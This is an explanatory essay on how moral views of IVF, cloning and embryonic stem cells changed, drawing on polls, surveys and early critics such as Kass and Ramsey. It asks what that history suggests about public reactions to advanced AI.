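# How moral views of IVF, cloning and embryonic stem cells changed, and what that suggests about reactions to AI

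## The three technologies and how moral reception is measured

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), cloning and embryonic stem cell research are three techniques in which scientists create or handle embryos in a laboratory. They arrived one after another between the late 1960s and the end of the 1990s, and churches, philosophers and some scientists raised moral objections to each. Millions of families have since used IVF, but nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human.

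The moral reception of a technology is how people judge it right or wrong over time, as shown in religious teaching, public opinion, law and use. The reception of IVF, cloning and embryonic stem cells is of interest again because people now raise moral objections to advanced AI (general-purpose systems at or beyond the level of the leading models of 2026), and the older cases are an obvious place to look when forecasting reactions to AI.

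### How IVF works, and why it leaves embryos over

IVF means joining egg and sperm outside the body and placing the embryo in a womb. It differs from artificial insemination, in which a doctor puts sperm into a woman and any fertilisation happens inside her body.

*IVF*, written for patients by Britain's National Health Service, describes a cycle of treatment. The woman first takes a drug for two or three weeks to shut down her natural cycle. She then injects herself daily for about two weeks with a medicine that makes her ovaries produce more eggs than usual. A doctor collects the eggs with a needle in around 20 minutes, and the laboratory fertilises them with sperm from her partner or a donor. A few days later a doctor passes an embryo, sometimes more than one, into her womb through a thin tube. The clinic may freeze any other suitable embryos for later attempts.

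There are usually other embryos, because most attempts fail and collecting eggs is the hard part. Georgina Chambers, who directs an Australian unit that keeps statistics on births, puts the chance of a live birth at about 30% for each cycle started at age 35, and 10% at 42. So clinics normally fertilise every mature egg they collect. *Analysis of Surplus Cryopreserved Blastocysts in Fresh Donor Oocyte Cycles* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,395 American patients who used donor eggs. The median patient received 20 eggs, of which 11 fertilised and 6 grew into usable embryos, and 5 embryos remained at the end. These numbers are high because the donors were young (median age 26), and the remaining embryos include ones that some patients may have planned to use later.

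If clinics made fewer embryos, fewer would be left over, but patients might be less likely to have a baby. Patients with seven eggs or fewer had a median of one embryo left over, and 29% of them had a baby. With eight to ten eggs, the median was two embryos and 53% had a baby. With fifteen or more, the median was six and 67% had a baby. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the birth rate levels off at seven to nine eggs, but in their grouped figures it keeps rising after that, though more slowly. This helps to explain why a couple paying for treatment might want every egg fertilised.

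*20 Years Since the Enactment of Italian Law No. 40/2004* reports that Italian clinics made about 101,000 transferable embryos in 2023, transferred 40,000 and froze 61,000. Patients typically choose at the start of treatment what should happen to any surplus embryos. *Surplus embryo donation* lists the usual options as discarding them, giving them to research, keeping them frozen or donating them to someone else. For anyone who thinks that an embryo has moral status, meaning that it can be wronged for its own sake, at least two of these options are grave matters, and they arise every day in the ordinary running of a fertility clinic.

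### Cloning and stem cells

Cloning also starts from an egg, but needs no sperm. The National Academies' *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) describes a method in which a scientist replaces an egg's chromosomes with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. A stimulus then makes the egg divide as if sperm had fertilised it. The embryo has the same nuclear genes as the person who supplied the body cell, but a little DNA outside the nucleus comes from the egg, so the copy is not perfect. Identical twins, who are natural clones, also show how much people with the same genes can differ.

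Cloning covers two practices that differ in what happens to the cloned embryo. In reproductive cloning, a doctor or vet places the embryo in a womb, aiming at a birth. In research cloning, also known as therapeutic cloning, scientists keep the embryo in the laboratory and take cells from it. The American scientists on the National Academies panel backed a ban on human reproductive cloning but wanted the law to permit research cloning. Someone who objects to destroying embryos may object more to research cloning, because it always destroys the embryo.

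Embryonic stem cells come from human embryos about five days after fertilisation, when the embryo is a hollow ball with a small clump of cells inside that would go on to form the body. Researchers remove the clump, which normally destroys the embryo, and grow it in a dish, where the cells keep multiplying and can become any tissue. Most of the embryos are surplus ones donated by IVF patients, so the stem cell dispute grew directly out of IVF practice. The cells are removed well before the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, which Britain's Warnock Committee proposed in 1984. This limit constrains researchers but has little effect on fertility clinics, which keep embryos growing for a week at most, as von Schondorf-Gleicher, Mochizuki and colleagues (2022) note in *Revisiting selected ethical aspects of current clinical in vitro fertilization (IVF) practice*.

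Reprogrammed stem cells gave researchers an alternative to embryonic stem cells that requires no egg or embryo. Scientists take an ordinary adult cell and switch on a handful of genes that are active in early embryos, which returns the cell to an embryo-like state from which it can become many kinds of tissue. The cells can also come from the patient who needs them, which provides the genetic match that had been one of the main attractions of research cloning. But reprogramming raises moral questions of its own. *Reproductive Cloning Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, points out that reprogramming suggests new routes to reproductive cloning, and several companies are trying to turn body cells into eggs.

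### Chronology

- Nineteenth century: a Philadelphia doctor named Pancoast inseminates an unconscious patient with a medical student's sperm and does not tell her. The writer Robin Marantz Henig, in a podcast interview, Distillations' *IVF* (2025), calls it the first known case of donor insemination. For a long time afterwards the law treated such women as adulterers and their children as illegitimate.
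- 1969: Robert Edwards, a Cambridge embryologist, fertilises human eggs in the laboratory. Others had announced the same feat from the 1940s on, but Chertman, in *The Pursuit of Parenthood*, thinks Edwards was probably the first to do it.
- 25 July 1978: Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, is born in England after years of work by Edwards, the surgeon Patrick Steptoe and Jean Purdy.
- 1996–97: Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, is born in Scotland in July 1996. Her makers announce it the following February.
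- 1998: James Thomson's group in Wisconsin isolates human embryonic stem cells.
- 2006–07: Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto reprograms mouse cells, and a year later Yamanaka's and Thomson's groups each do it with human cells.
- 2024: the world total of IVF births reaches somewhere between 13 and 17 million.

The last figure is a rough estimate. *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) reports the first attempt at a worldwide count, which estimated 10 to 13 million births up to 2018 after adjusting for missing data. Preliminary figures add three or four million since then.

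### Four measures of reception

Official religious teaching is the easiest of the four measures to put a date on because churches publish documents, but it reveals little about what members believe or do. Polls measure public opinion but have their own problems. A law is a binding decision, but the absence of one may mean only that nobody could agree. The United States has little federal regulation of IVF, which the historians Margaret Marsh and Wanda Ronner, whose book Chertman reviews, attribute to deadlock between the parties. Use shows what people do when their own family is at stake, but it also depends on money. IVF is rare in many poorer countries because few people there can afford it, whatever they think of it.

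In the United States in 2024 and early 2025, religious teaching, opinion, law and use each gave a different picture of how IVF was received. The Catholic Church taught, as it had for decades, that IVF is wrong because it separates conception from the marital act and because unused embryos are lost. But in Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025), 83% of U.S. Catholics said the church should allow couples to use IVF, as did 71% of those who go to Mass every week. In February 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court equated frozen embryos with living children and held clinics liable for destroying them by accident. The state legislature then shielded clinics from liability without settling whether an embryo is a person. American clinics reported 100,158 IVF babies for 2024, the first total above 100,000, according to ASRM (2026), the professional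 society for reproductive medicine.

### What a poll can and cannot show

Pollsters seldom ask the same question about IVF. Four American polls from 2024 show the differences: Pew Research Center's *Americans overwhelmingly say access to IVF is a good thing* (2024), an Associated Press poll reported in PBS NewsHour's *More than 6 in 10 Americans support protecting access* (2024), Russell's *Four in Five Americans Say IVF Should Be Legal* (2024), and Verasight's *Americans broadly support IVF access*.

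| Poll | What it asked about | Favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, April | Is access to IVF a good or a bad thing? | 70% |
| PBS NewsHour, July | Protecting access to IVF | over 60% |
| Russell, March | Should IVF be legal? | about 80% |
| Verasight, November | The right of infertility patients to pursue IVF | 74% |

These figures don't contradict each other, but comparing the lowest figure for one year with the highest for another could show a trend that doesn't exist. Verasight's 74% includes 21% who would allow IVF only with some restrictions. The pollster's example of a restriction was a rule against discarding unused embryos, a practice that religious critics oppose. Russell's poll came from an organisation that also advises on political messaging, so its choice of questions is worth checking.

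The spread is even wider among Catholics. The share on the favourable side was 65% when Pew asked whether access is a good thing and 83% when it asked whether the church should allow IVF. It was 53.5% in a survey of 1,000 Catholic voters that Catholic News Agency's *Poll* reports. When respondents to that survey were asked again after hearing the church's reasons, support fell nine points to 44.5% and opposition rose from 18.8% to 24.1%. The agency calls this a 14-point shift, but that figure is the change in the gap between the two sides. The result shows that some opinion about IVF is lightly held. A poll of this kind can't establish whether those respondents had changed their minds or were being polite about a teaching they had just heard.

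Sampling error is the uncertainty in a poll that comes from asking only some people. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is ±3.1 percentage points. (Verasight reports 3.4 for its 1,000, and published margins are often slightly higher after pollsters weight the sample to match the population.) Comparing two polls combines their errors, giving a margin of about 4.4 points for two samples of 1,000, so a rise from 60% to 63% may be chance. Smaller groups have wider margins. Roughly three in ten Catholics go to Mass weekly, so Pew's Catholic sample includes about 540 of them, with a margin above four points. The 17-point gap between them and other Catholics over IVF is much larger than sampling error would likely produce. These margins don't account for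 bad wording or people who refuse to answer.

Thinking something is wrong is different from wanting it banned. Many people think adultery is wrong but would not send anyone to prison for it. Similarly, the newspaper The Baptist Record cites a finding that 25% of Americans who worship weekly consider IVF morally wrong, but this doesn't mean a quarter of them want the clinics shut. People can also support a ban without relying on a moral judgment. The National Academies panel based its case for banning reproductive cloning on scientific and medical evidence, and left the ethical issues to a wider national debate. Even a firm principle predicts people's views of a technology less well than one might expect. In a Pew survey, about a third of Americans said the statement that an embryo is a person with rights described their view extremely or very well. Of these, 59% still called access to IVF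 a good thing and 13% a bad one.

Comparisons over decades are also difficult because the technology itself changes, a problem that larger samples can't fix. When Gallup polled Americans about IVF in 1978, the technique was a last resort for women with blocked fallopian tubes. *Use of in vitro fertilization* (Asplund, 2019) reports that ethical debate in most countries had moved from IVF itself to its use by older mothers, single women and same-sex couples, and to surrogacy and the genetic testing of embryos. A respondent who approves of "IVF" today may be approving of much more than a respondent in 1978 was, or may be thinking only of a married couple having a baby.

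### Four readings of the record

People draw four different lessons from this history. One is that moral resistance fades with use, as people come to know families who had a child through a procedure that once seemed strange. Another is that the early objectors saw real dangers, and later acceptance doesn't prove them wrong. Some people credit public institutions, arguing that committees, regulators and legislatures settled the disputes by setting limits most people could accept. Others doubt that familiarity overcomes every objection, because some refusals have lasted, above all the refusal of human reproductive cloning. These lessons can be combined, and the same one need not fit all three technologies.

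## The view that moral resistance fades with use

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the American magazine *Reason*, took this view in the magazine when Robert Edwards won a Nobel Prize in 2010 for his work on IVF. In *From Yuck to Yippee!*, Bailey argued that Edwards's career followed a path common to much new technology: "initial fear and loathing followed by a warm embrace".

His main evidence is a pair of polls. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought making test-tube babies was "against God's will". In August 1978, a month after Louise Brown's birth, Gallup found that 60% favoured IVF, and over half said they might try it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the size of the swing is uncertain.

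Bailey adds two older cases, contraception and donor insemination. An American law of 1873 punished the sale of contraceptives with up to five years' hard labour, and in 1915 a New York court convicted a man for handing over a copy of his wife's pamphlet on birth control. By 2010, 86% of Americans told Harris pollsters that the pill was good for society. In 1958 the Archbishop of Canterbury wanted Parliament to make donor insemination a crime, yet by 1976 as many as 500,000 children had been born through artificial insemination. From these cases Bailey predicts that most people will accept human cloning once a healthy clone is born, and genetic enhancement some time this century, when it becomes safe and effective.

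In *Pandora's Baby*, her history of IVF, the journalist Robin Marantz Henig describes a slower sequence by which a society gets used to a frightening technology. People at first resist it and expect the worst, then grudgingly permit it, then accept it, and eventually stop noticing it. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan quotes this account in his 2004 review of the book for Commonweal.

In *Pandora's Baby*, a magazine article with the same title as her book, Henig (2003) also used IVF to interpret the argument over cloning. She observed that critics of cloning, some of whom had also opposed IVF, were repeating the objections of the 1970s almost word for word. Leon Kass, who had opposed IVF in 1978 as a threat to "the humanness of our human life", was by 2003 advising President George W. Bush on cloning and warning about "the dignity of human procreation". Henig asked whether cloning, too, would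 go from monstrous to mundane, and left the question open. In her 2025 Distillations interview she still rejected the slippery slope as a reason to stop early research, but she thought society might need to restrain the editing of genes that children inherit. Her view is less of a prediction than Bailey's, because she thinks resistance tends to fade but that people who pay attention can still decide to stop.

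### How familiarity might change minds

Both writers treat the birth of a healthy baby as the turning point. Until then the public could only imagine what IVF would produce. Henig remembers a cartoon of an IVF laboratory where the babies in the vats were old enough to smoke cigars. Scientists had a more sober worry, that handling eggs and sperm might damage the chromosomes. Even at the end of 1981, when other countries already had IVF children, Howard Jones, the doctor responsible for the first American one, prepared two speeches for the birth, one of them in case of tragedy.

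These fears were about what the child would be like, so a normal child was direct evidence against them. Henig says newspapers reported each new IVF birth until there had been about fifty, all normal, and that people then worried less and paid less attention.

As a treatment spreads, more people have neighbours or relatives who have had it. *From “Frankenstein” to Families*, by e184, a company developing lab-made eggs and artificial wombs, suggests that anyone who knows twenty parents probably knows a family that exists because of IVF. That slightly overstates the odds in the United States, where the company puts assisted reproduction at 2.6% of births in 2022. At that rate, the chance that at least one of twenty unrelated births involved it is 1 − 0.974²⁰, or about 41%. At the 5% found in some European countries, the chance is about 64%.

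But contact with IVF families can't explain the Gallup result. In August 1978 only one IVF baby was publicly known, and almost nobody in Gallup's sample could have known an IVF family. If opinion did shift that summer, it shifted because of a single success.

Contact explains the acceptance of donor insemination even less well, because the families hid it. *Disclosing the use of donor gametes to donor-conceived children* reports that *Fertility and Sterility*, a medical journal, once recommended that couples using donor sperm discuss it only with their doctor and perhaps a religious counsellor. Doctors kept advising secrecy until about 1980. *Exploring Infertile Couples’ Decisions to Disclose Donor Conception to The Future Child* attributes the later openness to a fall in stigma as more people used assisted reproduction. On that account, stigma fell before the families became visible, whereas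 the contact explanation requires them to have been visible first.

It is also unclear how much the public shared the early horror. Bailey quotes a scientist's joke that the press, the pope and Nobel laureates attacked Edwards and his colleague Patrick Steptoe at once, but none of these critics represent the general population. In 1965 a Cornell professor asked his 200 first-year students whether the university clinic should prescribe the pill to women who asked for it. Most said yes, and regular churchgoers were nearly as supportive as the rest. Disgust did not always come first, either. According to BBVA OpenMind's *Ethics and Embryology*, the popular press first hailed Louise Brown as a miracle and her doctors as heroes, and it became clear only afterwards how many people objected to IVF.

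Once a benefit is ordinary, the practice around it can grow without much argument. Jones's clinic in Virginia at first treated only married couples who had no child together, and fertilised one egg at a time so that no embryos would be left over. Henig calls this a way of heading off anti-abortion critics. The clinic later began fertilising many eggs and freezing the spare embryos, with little public notice. An article on gene editing in The Conversation argues that such success has made Americans complacent about questions they never answered. It reports that support for some practices, such as using embryos in research, drops when pollsters explain what IVF involves. Some apparent acceptance may therefore be inattention, which could end if a court case or scandal put embryos back in the news.

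Meanwhile, people stop listening to the opponents. Callahan writes of IVF, "It worked. End of story." He thinks the theologian Paul Ramsey was probably right to object that the experiments put the future child at medical risk, and notes that nobody knows how many failures came before Louise Brown. Hardly anyone cared once she was born. Ramsey and Kass had to argue against thousands of happy parents, and younger ethicists were more willing to approve new medical research than to condemn it.

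In *Pandora's Baby*, a review of Henig's book of the same name, the Catholic reviewer Weber advises opponents never to use the slippery slope argument, because it takes only one brave researcher to make the prediction look exaggerated. She says that whether IVF is wrong in itself is a separate question, which the birth of a healthy baby doesn't answer. If she is right, successful use weakens objections that forecast harm much more than it weakens objections to the act itself.

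### Two surveys of familiarity

The mere exposure effect is psychologists' name for the idea that people come to like what they encounter often. Fortin and Abele (2015) looked for this effect in attitudes toward fertility medicine in *Increased Length of Awareness of Assisted Reproductive Technologies Fosters Positive Attitudes*. In March and April 2011, they surveyed 287 American women online, in three age groups between 24 and 49. The women said how long they had known about assisted reproduction and rated statements such as "infertility treatments are tampering with nature" on a nine-point scale.

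Women who had known about the treatments for longer were more favourable towards them. The regression weight was 0.188. With a single predictor and these test statistics, the correlation is the same size, so length of awareness accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in attitudes. The result was statistically significant, but it depends heavily on the 30 of 287 women who had known about the treatments for less than five years. Attitudes also differed by political party, averaging 6.4 for Democrats and 5.4 for Republicans, and length of awareness did not explain the gap.

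Two other results in the survey fit poorly with the familiarity view. Age made no difference to attitudes, and the 116 women who knew someone who had been through treatment were not significantly more favourable towards it than the others. The only significant difference was that they had less confidence in how the industry was regulated (4.6 against 5.1), perhaps because they had heard about it from friends who were paying for treatment.

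Malina, Roczniewska and Pooley (2021) tested contact more directly in *Contact, moral foundations or knowledge?*, a study of 817 students at a Polish university, most of them women. Of these, 254 said they personally knew someone who had undergone IVF. The students also took a 62-question test about IVF and filled in a questionnaire on moral foundations, the basic concerns (such as care, fairness and sanctity) people use to judge right and wrong. The researchers measured attitudes by asking students how willing they would be, for example, to have a woman undergoing IVF live in their city, be their friend or marry their son.

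Contact did very little. Students who knew an IVF patient averaged 4.81 out of 5 and the others 4.72. In the main analysis that difference fell just short of statistical significance, though a second test that made fewer assumptions did detect it. The researchers then added the other predictors in turn:

| Predictors in the model | Share of variation in attitudes explained |
|---|---|
| Contact alone | 0.4% |
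| Contact and moral foundations | 14.9% |
| Contact, moral foundations and knowledge of IVF | 18.6% |

Students who cared most about preventing harm and about fairness were more accepting, and those who cared most about sanctity were less so. Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, which left little room for any effect of contact to show. When Malina and colleagues divided the students into positive and less positive, and allowed for morals and knowledge, those who knew a patient had about twice the odds of being positive. The scale also measures willingness to live alongside a patient, so someone who would welcome her as a daughter-in-law could still think that IVF is wrong.

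Neither survey can show that familiarity causes approval, because each collected people's answers only once. Approval could easily lead to familiarity instead. A woman who approves of IVF is more likely to read about it and remember it, and her friends are more likely to tell her about their own treatment.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 60% of people approve of IVF and nobody ever changes their mind. Patients confide in half of the approving people they know but only a quarter of the disapproving ones. Out of every 100 people, 30 approvers and 10 disapprovers then know a patient, so approval in that group is 75%. Among the other 60, 30 approve, or 50%. A survey would find a 25-point gap between the two groups, although contact had changed nobody's opinion.

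The evidence on knowledge has a similar problem, since a supporter who is guessing may pick the reassuring answer, which was the correct one on some of the Polish test questions. Malina and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causes. The word "fosters" in Fortin and Abele's title implies a causal effect that their data don't show. Better evidence would come from questioning the same people repeatedly, before and after a friend or relative told them about having IVF.

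### What the view predicts for AI

If moral resistance fades with use, people should object to AI less after using it for some years than they did before. Their objections should weaken soonest for uses that have plainly helped someone they know, and last longest for uses that few people have tried. Critics who forecast a disaster should lose their audience if it doesn't happen, whether or not anyone has answered their arguments. A visible disaster should strengthen objections, a risk the IVF doctor Howard Jones prepared for by having a second speech ready in case the baby was not healthy.

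Few writers on IVF have compared it with AI. The closest is a critic of reproductive technology, who sees the fading of resistance as a warning. Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Tearing Human Biology Apart* (2020) describes an experiment in which 277 people read short scenarios about robots designed for love or for sex. Participants viewed both kinds negatively, and women disliked the sex robots most. The writer then wonders whether this distaste will shift as it did with IVF, the sale of eggs and surrogacy. She and Bailey expect much the same outcome but disagree about whether it would be good.

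One comparison from marketing research gives less support to the view that resistance fades with use. Bayes Business School's *How emotions affect public acceptance of products and markets*, which introduces a study of the American fertility industry, groups AI with vaccines and genetically modified food as markets that stay controversial. The vaccine example weakens the view because few medical products have been used by more people for longer.

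It is also unclear what AI's equivalent of a healthy IVF baby would be. Louise Brown's healthy birth in 1978 was good evidence about IVF children because she was one. Years of useful work by today's AI systems are weaker evidence about a much more capable system that nobody has built yet, and some of the most serious objections are about that system. Familiarity might still make people less afraid of it, but they would have less reason to be reassured than parents had in 1978.

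### Counting only the accepted technologies

Bailey's three examples all end in acceptance because he chose ones that did. To learn how often moral resistance fades, one would have to start with every technology that met such resistance, including those that people kept rejecting or abandoned, and count how many won acceptance. Bailey acknowledges an obvious awkward case but says he will "set aside the long fight over abortion" before turning to contraception and insemination. The same selection problem applies to e184, which uses the acceptance of IVF to predict acceptance of its own products and has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

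The thesis is also hard to prove wrong. Bailey says the public is "still in the yuck phase" about genetic enhancement, but one could say this of any technology for as long as people reject it. His forecast about cloning has no date and applies only once a healthy clone is born.

Bailey could reply that his claim covers only technologies that turn out to be safe and effective, so the failures don't count. This restriction is reasonable, but it makes the thesis much less useful for forecasting, because the two sides are often arguing about whether a technology will turn out to be safe. Nobody could have known in advance which speech Howard Jones would need.

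## The view that the early objectors saw real dangers

People who objected to IVF before 1978 saw not knowing how the first child would turn out as a reason to stop. Paul Ramsey, a Protestant professor of religion at Princeton, and Leon Kass, a doctor and biochemist then working in Washington, argued this years before Louise Brown's birth. They also thought there was something wrong with making children in a laboratory, even if every child was healthy. Anyone who says today that the early objectors saw real dangers could mean the risk to children's health or the wrong of making them in a laboratory, and health studies can settle only the question of risk.

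### A child who could not consent

Ramsey put his case to doctors in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1972. He also judged IVF impermissible in *On In Vitro Fertilization*, which the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life reissued in 2021. The core of the argument, as the paediatrician John Lantos describes it in *IVF, Culture Wars, and "Joy"*, is that the research was unethical because the fetuses and babies it created could not consent.

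Kass spelled this out in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 1971, in an article that appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972). He started from the rules for medical experiments, which had become a pressing subject after the crimes of Nazi doctors. A researcher may expose people to risk if they agree to it. A young child can't agree, but may still receive a risky treatment meant to help that child. An IVF embryo can't agree either, and IVF doesn't treat it for anything, because it doesn't exist until the procedure creates it. Kass concluded that doctors had no ethical way to begin using IVF.

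Kass thought the risk to children conceived by IVF was unknown, not necessarily high. In a recent mouse experiment, only 4% of the eggs had produced live young. These looked normal, but nobody had searched systematically for subtler defects, and nobody had yet managed IVF in monkeys. Even healthy monkeys would not rule out intellectual disability in human children. This concern does not depend on whether an embryo is a person. Kass compared IVF with giving a pregnant woman thalidomide, a drug known to cause birth defects, where the injured child is a victim whatever one thinks of the fetus.

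Without IVF, though, this particular child would never exist, and Asplund notes that people have defended IVF on the ground that being born is better than not being born. Kass had already argued that only someone who thought parents had an overriding right or duty to have a biological child could set his objection aside. That doesn't quite answer the defence, because a person could think a life with some disability worth living without holding any view about parents' rights. Kass was at least consistent, since he also thought that a couple who both carried the gene for the same severe disease should adopt.

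Ramsey relied on the old medical principle "do no harm". The philosopher Samuel Gorovitz considered three readings of it in a paper for a federal panel, included in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). He disparaged Ramsey as "the leading Cassandra" of the debate, though Cassandra's prophecies were correct. He argued that if doctors must intend no harm, the IVF researchers already complied. If they must do no harm on balance, only incompetent doctors break the rule. If they must risk no harm, most of medicine would have to stop. But Gorovitz left out the reading closest to what Ramsey and Kass meant, that a doctor may not risk harming one person to benefit another.

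### What a healthy baby could show

Louise Brown alone was weak evidence about the size of the risk, because even if IVF damaged one child in three, the first would have had a two-in-three chance of being fine. The fifty or so normal births that newspapers later reported were much better evidence. If fifty children in a row have no visible defect, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 6%, because 0.94⁵⁰ is a little under 0.05. The Congressional Research Service put the ordinary rate of birth defects in the United States at about 5%. Kass had also feared that the children would be sterile or have learning difficulties, which would take much longer to find out.

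None of these births shows that it was right to go ahead. Kass told a conference that a well-meaning researcher who was "lucky in the result" would still have carried out an unethical experiment. Lantos, who doesn't oppose IVF, partly agrees. He describes Edwards and Steptoe as very careful scientists who were also lucky, and thinks most of today's research ethics committees would have turned them down. Edwards himself said he would probably still be in jail if the babies hadn't been normal.

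Taken literally, though, Kass's position would have ruled out IVF for ever, however safe it was. He wrote that nobody should attempt a human birth until the risk was known to be no greater than usual, but also that only human births could fully reveal the risk to humans. In practice he proposed something milder, a voluntary moratorium with studies in monkeys as the minimum before anyone tried to make a baby.

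### Manufacture, and the next step

Kass's second objection was that IVF treats a desire rather than a disease. A woman with blocked tubes is still infertile after having an IVF baby. He called the desire "perfectly normal", but thought that describing childlessness as a disease would weaken the link between marriage and having children, and would encourage people to justify every later technique as further treatment. Edwards answered that insulin, false teeth and spectacles also leave the underlying condition unchanged. That seems a good reply to the claim that IVF isn't medicine, but it doesn't address Kass's worry about later techniques.

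The worry rested on a contrast between begetting a child and making one. Parents who conceive through sex accept whatever child results, whereas in a laboratory somebody inspects the embryo and decides whether it is good enough. Ramsey drew attention to this willingness to discard "mishaps", which he said must trouble anyone who thinks that a human life begins at any point before birth. The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor makes a similar case in Mind Matters' *In Vitro Fertilization (IVF) and the Human Industrial Revolution*, where he warns of children made to order as soldiers, slaves and organ donors. That prediction could turn out false, but his claim that sorting embryos by genetic quality already wrongs them doesn't depend on whether such children are ever born.

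Kass also said that IVF was a giant step towards full laboratory control of reproduction. Critics called this a thin-end-of-the-wedge argument and said that one step needn't lead to another. In his Ethics Advisory Board paper, Kass replied that they had misunderstood him. His point was mainly about logic, and concerned whether the reason given for the first step already justifies the later ones. If a government funds IVF so that a married couple can have a child who is biologically theirs, that reason doesn't extend beyond the couple. But if it funds IVF because infertility deserves treatment by any means that works, the same reason also justifies surrogate mothers and, one day, artificial wombs.

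The views of Joseph Fletcher, a theologian at the University of Virginia's medical school and the best-known defender of the new techniques, supported the wedge argument that accepting IVF could lead to accepting more extreme practices. Fletcher judged acts only by their results, so he would "vote for" IVF with donors, and also for cloning first-rate soldiers and scientists if a tyrant's own clones made them necessary. However, most people who later accepted IVF never accepted Fletcher's principle, so its acceptance did not lead to everything his reasoning allowed.

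### Watson and Corea

James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, objected to IVF on practical rather than religious grounds. On 28 January 1971 he gave a congressional panel a talk on the *Potential Consequences of Experimentation with Human Eggs*, which later appeared in the Atlantic as an article about "the clonal man". He argued that cloning a person requires skill in handling human eggs, which doctors treating infertility were about to acquire. According to The Atlas Society's *Cloning* (2001), he wanted a public debate before that happened. Lantos writes that Watson also expected IVF babies to have defects and thought some would have to be killed. In 1974 Watson warned Congress that a successful embryo transfer would cause political and moral uproar around the world.

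The Washington Examiner's *Liberalism and Cloning* places Watson, Kass and the liberal legal scholar Laurence Tribe on one side of the early cloning debate, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg on the other. The alarm therefore extended beyond religious and conservative critics. Watson's warnings were unusually easy to check because nearly all of them were forecasts.

Feminist critics asked what the research was doing to women. In *The Mother Machine* (1985), the American journalist Gena Corea argued that a mostly male profession was experimenting on women's bodies, and that a trade in eggs and wombs would follow. Her concern about experimentation deserved investigation. Lantos reports that 282 women took part in the British trials between 1969 and 1978. Some had life-threatening complications, and hardly any had a chance of a baby. He says the women clearly understood this.

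But Kass had questioned that in 1971. He complained that the published papers contained almost nothing about what the women had been told, and he cited a March 1970 news report about Sylvia Allen, a 34-year-old housewife who hoped to receive an embryo within two to six weeks. The transfer never took place. The report doesn't show what the doctors told her in private, but it suggests that at least one patient expected more than was then possible.

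On commerce, Asplund describes egg sharing, in which some British clinics give a woman free treatment if she donates some of her eggs. She receives no cash, but if she can't afford IVF, the offer may feel much like payment. Researchers could measure whether poorer women accept such offers more often, but that wouldn't show whether the bargain degrades them.

The same division runs through all four critics:

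| Critic | What events could test | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | IVF may injure the child | Nobody may accept that risk for a child; procreation belongs to the sexual union of a married couple |
| Kass | Defects; embryo banks and genetic alteration; a huge public bill | Making a child in a laboratory turns it into a product |
| Watson | Defects; a route to cloning; worldwide uproar | Very little |
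| Corea | Women suffer for poor odds; markets in eggs and wombs grow | Using a woman's body as raw material degrades her |

Asplund's own verdict is that few of the feared effects came about, though that applies only to the middle column.

### Fletcher's and Edwards's replies

Fletcher thought the ideas in the right-hand column were the weakness of the whole case. He called the premise that life is sacred "neither verifiable nor falsifiable" and wrote that laws should not rest on what he regarded as private faith. Kass had charged that laboratory reproduction was no longer human. Fletcher replied that people are choosers and designers, so a planned conception is more human than an accidental one. He also agreed with Lederberg that a dictator must enslave people before he can breed them, so the danger of tyranny is political.

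Fletcher's own starting point can't be verified either. No experiment shows that results are all that count, or that needs come before rights. He was right to criticize opponents who presented articles of faith as facts, but he was doing something similar. Gorovitz was more careful. He compared deciding when an embryo becomes a person to deciding when a teenager becomes an adult. In both cases, biology limits the sensible answers, and a society has to choose among them. He himself would have given moral weight to a fetus from the point at which it can feel.

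Edwards also answered objections about the embryo. In a survey of the debate for the same federal panel, the ethicist LeRoy Walters lists Edwards's arguments: development begins before fertilisation, many people already accept contraceptive coils that probably expel early embryos, and the law and custom of abortion show that rights grow gradually. These arguments work mainly against people who accept coils and abortion. Kass pointed out that Edwards had also recalled seeing Louise Brown as eight cells in a dish and said, "She was beautiful then", which suggests that he thought of the embryo as already being her.

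Edwards and the lawyer David Sharpe had published a broader reply in Nature in May 1971. They defended the work because it could help infertile couples and help prevent inherited disease. They also wanted scientists to explain their research to the public early, even against their own interests, and to help design the rules for it. Kass wanted outside scrutiny too, but disagreed with them about whether the work should wait for it.

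The ambitions the objectors feared were real. Asplund quotes a 1936 New York Times article about fertilisation experiments in animals that raised the possibility of advocates of "race betterment" taking an interest. In 1999 Edwards said it would soon be a sin for parents to have a child with a heavy burden of genetic disease. He was also content to let parents choose a child's sex. He saw this as parental freedom, which is very different from state breeding programmes, but it was the kind of control over children that Kass feared.

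### How Kass changed his mind

By the time Kass wrote for the federal panel, Louise Brown was a few months old, and he no longer objected to IVF for a married couple using their own eggs and sperm. He said it affirmed the importance of descent, and he rejoiced with the Browns. Over half of naturally fertilised eggs fail to implant or stay implanted, so he thought letting unused embryos die was no worse than what happens to any couple trying for a baby. He also opposed a legal ban.

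On risk, he now said it was enough if IVF was no more dangerous than ordinary conception. He presented this as a change, though his 1971 article had allowed for the same standard in passing. The real change was in the argument around it. In 1971 he had said that carriers of severe genetic disease should not have children. Now he said that since society lets carriers have children, it would be unfair to hold infertile couples to a stricter rule. He also suggested that the love of parents who badly wanted a child might offset a slightly higher risk. He thought his side had spent too much effort on bodily harm, which everyone understands, and too little on what was distinctive about IVF.

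His remaining objections were to what IVF might lead to. He opposed experiments on embryos because he thought an embryo deserved respect even if it had no right to life. He also did not want to encourage surrogacy or embryo donation, which he thought would confuse children about whose they were. And he opposed federal funding. If 500,000 American women could conceive only through IVF, at $5,000 to $10,000 a baby, the bill would be $2.5 to $5 billion. Overall, his view was still negative, "though less intensely so".

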